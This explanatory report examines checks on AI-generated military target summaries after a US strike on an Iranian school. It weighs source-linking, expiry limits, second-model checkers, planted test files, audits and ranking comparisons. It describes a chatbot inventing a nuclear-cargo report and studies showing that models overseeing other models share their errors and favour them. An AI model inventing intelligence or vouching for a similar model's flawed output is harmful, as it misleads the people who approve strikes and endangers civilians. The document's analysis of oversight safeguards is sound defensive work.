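Some critics of the mission's conclusion do not defend the strike. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) says there is no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict, but finds the mission's reasoning unpersuasive. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

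One difficulty is deciding which crime the strike would fall under. Indiscriminate attacks include those that aren't directed at a specific military objective. A strike on a school fits that description in one sense, but these missiles hit a building that someone had selected. The ICRC's study lists launching an indiscriminate attack as a war crime under customary law, but the Rome Statute has no separate crime of that name.

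According to Ynet, the mission found that US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Most press accounts instead describe an old database label. The difference affects which checks were feasible, because a force pursuing one person on a fresh tip has less time to check than a force working through a list of buildings.

The main dispute is over what the people involved knew. Just Security wrote in March that nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known the building was a working school, which would rule out the most direct charge under the Rome Statute. Later reports described warnings about outdated records. Woodcock and Dorsey also cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who said in a documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, and that managers knew this wasn't happening.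 Woodcock and Dorsey consider it arguably reckless to keep using information known to be outdated.

That argument is stronger against the institution than against any one officer. An officer may know that many records are old without knowing that this building might be a school, and a court would probably want evidence that a particular person understood the danger and went ahead. The wording of the alerts that senior officials reportedly bypassed could provide that evidence. The US military may not ask whether anyone knowingly took that risk. After the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, its investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but the military declined to call the attack a war crime because that label was "typically reserved for intentional acts".

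## Which added checks would help, and what is the evidence?

Linking every sentence of a summary to its source would probably help most for the time it takes, because it could expose four of the five errors in the Torvale file. It wouldn't reveal the college, because that requires evidence from outside the file. Most of the research on such checks comes from search engines, medicine and laboratory experiments, and no public study seems to have tested any of them on target folders.

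### What changed in Maven after Minab?

After the strike on the school, US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. Bloomberg reported the changes in September 2026, and The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* summarises its report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The military also added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

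Adding the open-source material is probably the most valuable change, because it can catch an error that was in the data before any model read it. The Minab school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The college at Torvale might well have a website too. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public maps automatically and send any mismatch to a person. But public maps contain mistakes, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. In a poorly mapped town, a school's absence from the map is very weak evidence that no school is there.

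Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school that a database lists as a barracks, someone has to get the record changed, and until then another program or a later analyst can use the old entry.

There is little evidence of how well the new features work. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they look for anything that would "disqualify a target", and they have reportedly caught some anomalies. No public data show how many problems they miss or how often they raise a false alarm. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are actually civilian sites, and that the software flags 8 of them along with 5% of the other 990. Analysts would get about 58 flags. At half an hour each, checking them would take 29 hours, compared with 500 hours to check every target, but the software would miss two civilian sites.

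Reviewers might also look less carefully at targets that Maven hasn't flagged. Before the Minab strike, some already expected Maven to catch stale records, and they now have more reason to. The timing of the recheck also matters. According to Torpey, staff fed the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. A recheck before the ranking could remove such a site before anyone plans a strike on it.

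### Comparing the other proposals

The hours in this table are illustrative. They assume 1,000 targets, each with a five-sentence summary like Torvale's.

| Check | Planted errors it could catch | Staff-hours | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link from each sentence to its source | Invented fact, dropped caveat, stale fact, wrong merge | 42 | Audits of citations in AI search and medical answers |
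| Expiry limit on first-hand observations | Stale fact | 100, plus new imagery | Tests of models with outdated documents |
| Second model as checker | Invented fact, possibly others | 10 | Studies of errors that models share |
| Human judgement recorded first | All except the skewed ranking | 167 | A small radiology experiment |
| Inserted test files | None directly | 10 | Laboratory experiments on rare objects |
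| Random audit of 100 files | All except the skewed ranking, in the files sampled | 200 | Sampling statistics |
| Comparison of rankings | Skewed ranking | A few | Experiments with repeated reports |

### Links from every sentence to its source

With this check, the software shows the passage behind each sentence of a summary. At Torvale, a reviewer would see "possibly" beside the first sentence, a 2022 date beside the second and "Torvale Cross" beside the third. The fourth sentence, about the intercepted call, would have no passage beside it. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds to compare each sentence with its source, five sentences take two and a half minutes.

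Torpey describes a recent case in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely reported that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship. If the analyst had been required to attach an original report to that claim, someone would probably have noticed much sooner that there wasn't one.

However, a model can cite a real source for a claim that the source doesn't support. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four search engines that wrote answers with citations. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that when GPT-4o answered medical questions with web search, its sources failed to support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half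 of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

Those systems are old, and they had to find their sources on the open web. A current model given five notes should do better, so these figures are not an estimate for Maven. They do show why someone has to read the linked passage. A simple database search can confirm within seconds, without a language model, that a report's serial number exists, but it can't confirm that the report describes the right building.

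How the software displays its sources probably matters a great deal, because people tend to trust an answer with many citations whether or not they open them. If the source passage appears next to the sentence, the reviewer sees the word "possibly" without clicking. The software could also record which passages reviewers open, which would show whether they use the links.

### Dates and expiry limits

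US forces already limit how old the intelligence behind a target can be, but the recorded date may show only when someone last edited a remark. A better rule would measure age from the last first-hand observation of the building, and software would take that date from the original report.

At Torvale, a one-year limit on that basis would have removed the building from the list in 2023, unless the software also counted the lorries at Torvale Cross. An expiry limit therefore works much better once someone has checked the links.

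Stating in words that a note has expired might help the model too, as it helped the larger models that Ahmed and colleagues tested on outdated guidance. Software could label note B "expired: nobody has observed this building since 2022" before the model reads it. Nobody has tested that wording on intelligence reports.

The consequence of passing the limit matters just as much, since senior officials reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike. A hard stop would remove the target from the list until someone had looked at it again or a named officer had given a written reason for keeping it. That officer could still be wrong, but would have to consider one particular building instead of dismissing a general warning.

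A single strict limit would also remove many real military sites, such as buried missile silos, which are rarely converted to civilian use. An ordinary two-storey building can change hands in a month. It would make more sense to set short limits for buildings that civilians could easily take over, and longer ones for bunkers and runways. The 100 hours in the table are based on 400 of the 1,000 targets having expired and an analyst spending 15 minutes on each new image. The new images also require satellite time, which other users want in wartime.

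### Can a second model check the first?

A second model is a weaker check than a second, independent reviewer would be, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models' mistakes were unrelated, this would happen about a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

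*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, found that models grading other models' answers gave better marks to those whose mistakes resembled their own. It also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Similarly, the 18 models in the 2026 comparison agreed with one another, but not with human readers, about which sentences were important. These studies used test questions and web documents, and models could share more or fewer errors on target folders.

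Which errors a second model catches depends partly on its task. If it receives only the Torvale summary and has to assess whether the summary looks reliable, it has nothing to check the sentences against. If it receives each sentence with the cited note and has to assess whether the note supports the sentence, it would very likely detect that the intercept is missing, and might detect the lost "possibly". It would probably need explicit questions about dates and place names to catch the stale fact and the wrong merge. It might miss the skewed ranking entirely if it also gives extra weight to repeated news reports.

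For these reasons, a checking model should be allowed to raise doubts about a target but never to clear one. A wrongly flagged sentence takes an analyst about two minutes to check, and the 10 hours in the table allow for 300 flagged sentences at that rate. But if the model wrongly clears a summary, an analyst may skip the comparison that would have found the error.

Running a second model on every summary would leave less computing power for the model that writes them. Harper reports that James Mazol, the Pentagon official who gave the figures for Maven's users, called compute "one of our biggest challenges" because classified work needs secure machines.

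### Recording a human judgement first

Under this proposal, an analyst would read the original notes and write a short judgement before seeing the model's summary. For Torvale, the analyst might write "possibly a workshop, last seen in use in 2022". The summary's confident first sentence would then conflict with the analyst's written judgement.

Fogliato and colleagues tested this order of work in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. So the procedure seems to reduce reliance on the AI without making people better at telling good advice from bad. It could still be worth using when the advice is about whether to bomb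 a building.

The radiologists took no longer when they had to answer first, but they were going to look at the X-ray anyway. An intelligence analyst who uses a summary usually wants to avoid reading the whole file. At ten minutes per target, reading the notes first would take 167 hours for 1,000 targets, and real folders can be far longer than Torvale's. A force could save time by requiring analysts to read the notes first only for buildings in towns and for targets that would need a casualty estimate if the description were wrong.

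### Inserting known false files

Airport security services insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. Targeting staff could similarly plant errors in a few summaries and count how many the reviewers find. The Torvale file would work well for this because it has one error of each kind and a known answer.

Planted errors could also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Reviewers may similarly miss more serious errors in summaries if those errors are rare, and planting errors regularly would make reviewers encounter them more often. Spotting an object in a picture is quite different from checking a text, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

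Estimating reviewers' detection rate precisely takes many test files. If they catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate is 70%, but the true rate could easily be between about 56% and 81%. A force that adds 20 test files for every 1,000 real targets would have to review 2,500 real targets to collect those 50 results. It would also need separate counts for each kind of error, because reviewers who find every invented report may still miss most wrong merges.

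Putting false information into a system that sends out strike orders is dangerous. The safest approach would be to alter only a copy of the summary and leave the target folder unchanged. The software would reveal the error as soon as the reviewer had decided, and would block the altered copy from reaching any target list.

### Random audits back to the original reports

In a random audit, a separate team picks approved files by chance and traces each statement back to the original reports. At two hours per file, auditing 100 files takes 200 hours. The audit directly protects only the targets in the sample, but it gives commanders an estimated error rate for the other approved files.

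A clean result would still leave some doubt. If 3% of all the files were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no wrong files about 5% of the time:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

After finding no errors in 100 files, auditors could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 3%. In a campaign of 13,000 targets, that could still mean up to 390 wrong files. The audit should also include some targets below the cut line, such as the depot at Torvale Cross, and staff should repeat it whenever a supplier changes the model.

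An audit helps only if commanders act on it, and the Israeli army reportedly approved Lavender for wide use after a sample check found about 10% of its results wrong. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, points out that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would ensure a close examination of the failure that caused the harm, and would complement random audits, which can find the same weakness before anyone is killed.

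### Comparing rankings across regions and groups

A ranking can be biased even when every file in it is accurate, so staff have to test the whole list. The simplest way is to shuffle the candidates or remove reprinted news articles, then rerun the ranking. This takes some computing time and perhaps an hour of an analyst's work.

Differences between regions are harder to interpret. If 15 of the top 20 targets are in the north, the model may be biased towards the north, or the enemy may have put most of its missiles there. One way to check is to change only the place names in a set of files and see whether the rankings change. Staff could do the same with ethnic or religious terms in descriptions of people. A model that passes may still have a bias that nobody tested for, and the test can't show whether the original ranking was right. The experiments with repeated reports and with regions in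 simulated wars give good reason to run these comparisons, but none used a real target list.

### What do current rules require?

The Pentagon office that oversees testing during development had no formally approved policy for AI when it last updated its public page. The page, from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, refers testers to a guidebook and "emerging guidance" in the meantime. Even if a guidebook recommended every check described above, nobody would be obliged by it to carry them out.

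Testing rules for weapons in general have gaps too. GAO, the congressional auditor, compared them with leading practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting feedback from users. It found some of these practices in the policies for buying software, but they were largely missing from the policies covering most weapons spending.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making repeated benchmark tests a formal part of defence testing. This would suit language models well, because Maven's supplier changed within months. But Shoker and Dorsey argue that testing the model alone is not enough, since a model that behaves acceptably on a fixed benchmark may still cause trouble when hurried staff have to process thousands of its outputs. They want testers to examine the whole system,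 including the data, screens, operators and pace of work. Planted test files would do part of this, because they measure what reviewers catch as well as what the model gets wrong.

The main civilian harm rules are in Department of Defense Instruction 3000.17, issued in December 2023. It is unclear how much of the instruction the Pentagon still applies after its staff cuts. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports this work, shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025, according to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress. The Brennan Center considered the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate and warned that the Trump administration might weaken them further.

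In section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, the latest in force, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models. The framework is general, and the act doesn't prescribe any test for target summaries.

The act for 2027 could go further. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe a Senate provision to keep lethal force under human authority. The provision would guarantee that a person approves each strike, but it wouldn't necessarily require anyone to compare a summary with its sources. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, also see important gaps in the Senate's measures for protecting civilians. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal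 Year 2027* (2026) is still a bill in its latest version, dated 8 December, so nothing in it binds the Pentagon yet.

### Do more checks cost too much speed?

The main objection to all these proposals is that they slow a force down, and delay can also kill people. An enemy launcher may fire on troops or a city because someone was reading source notes instead of approving a strike on it. Speed is also official policy. The January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists seven projects intended to "accelerate war-winning efforts".

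In March, Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI did the initial screening of data in the Iran campaign so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification, according to an interview carried by Jewish World Review. Critics can reply that using some of the saved time for checks serves that stated purpose. But Steven Feldstein, the former official who doubts that faster strikes bring victory, told O'Connor that forces mainly use these systems to generate "as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible".

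The actual pace of the war left room for more checking than the objection suggests. At the campaign's average of about 342 targets a day, comparing each summary with its linked sources would have taken about 14 staff-hours:

342 × 2.5 minutes ≈ 14 hours

Two people could do that, one on each twelve-hour shift. Even the half-hour check would have taken about 171 hours a day, or 14 to 15 people on twelve-hour shifts, in a force whose targeting software has more than 100,000 users. Not all of those users have the training or clearance to check a target folder. A shortage of qualified people could be an obstacle, which is a reason to train more of them.

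Targeting staff may not be the main limit on the pace of a long war either. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference where Mazol spoke that the department still had to work out whether its supply chains could sustain such a campaign for months or years. A strike on the wrong building also wastes a missile, which matters more when missiles are scarce.

The objection is much stronger for dynamic targeting, where nobody has time to read a long folder or wait for an audit. Only checks that software can finish in seconds remain practical, such as confirming that a cited report exists, showing the date of the last first-hand observation and comparing the location with public maps. The officer approving the attack could then read the most important source passage instead of the summary.
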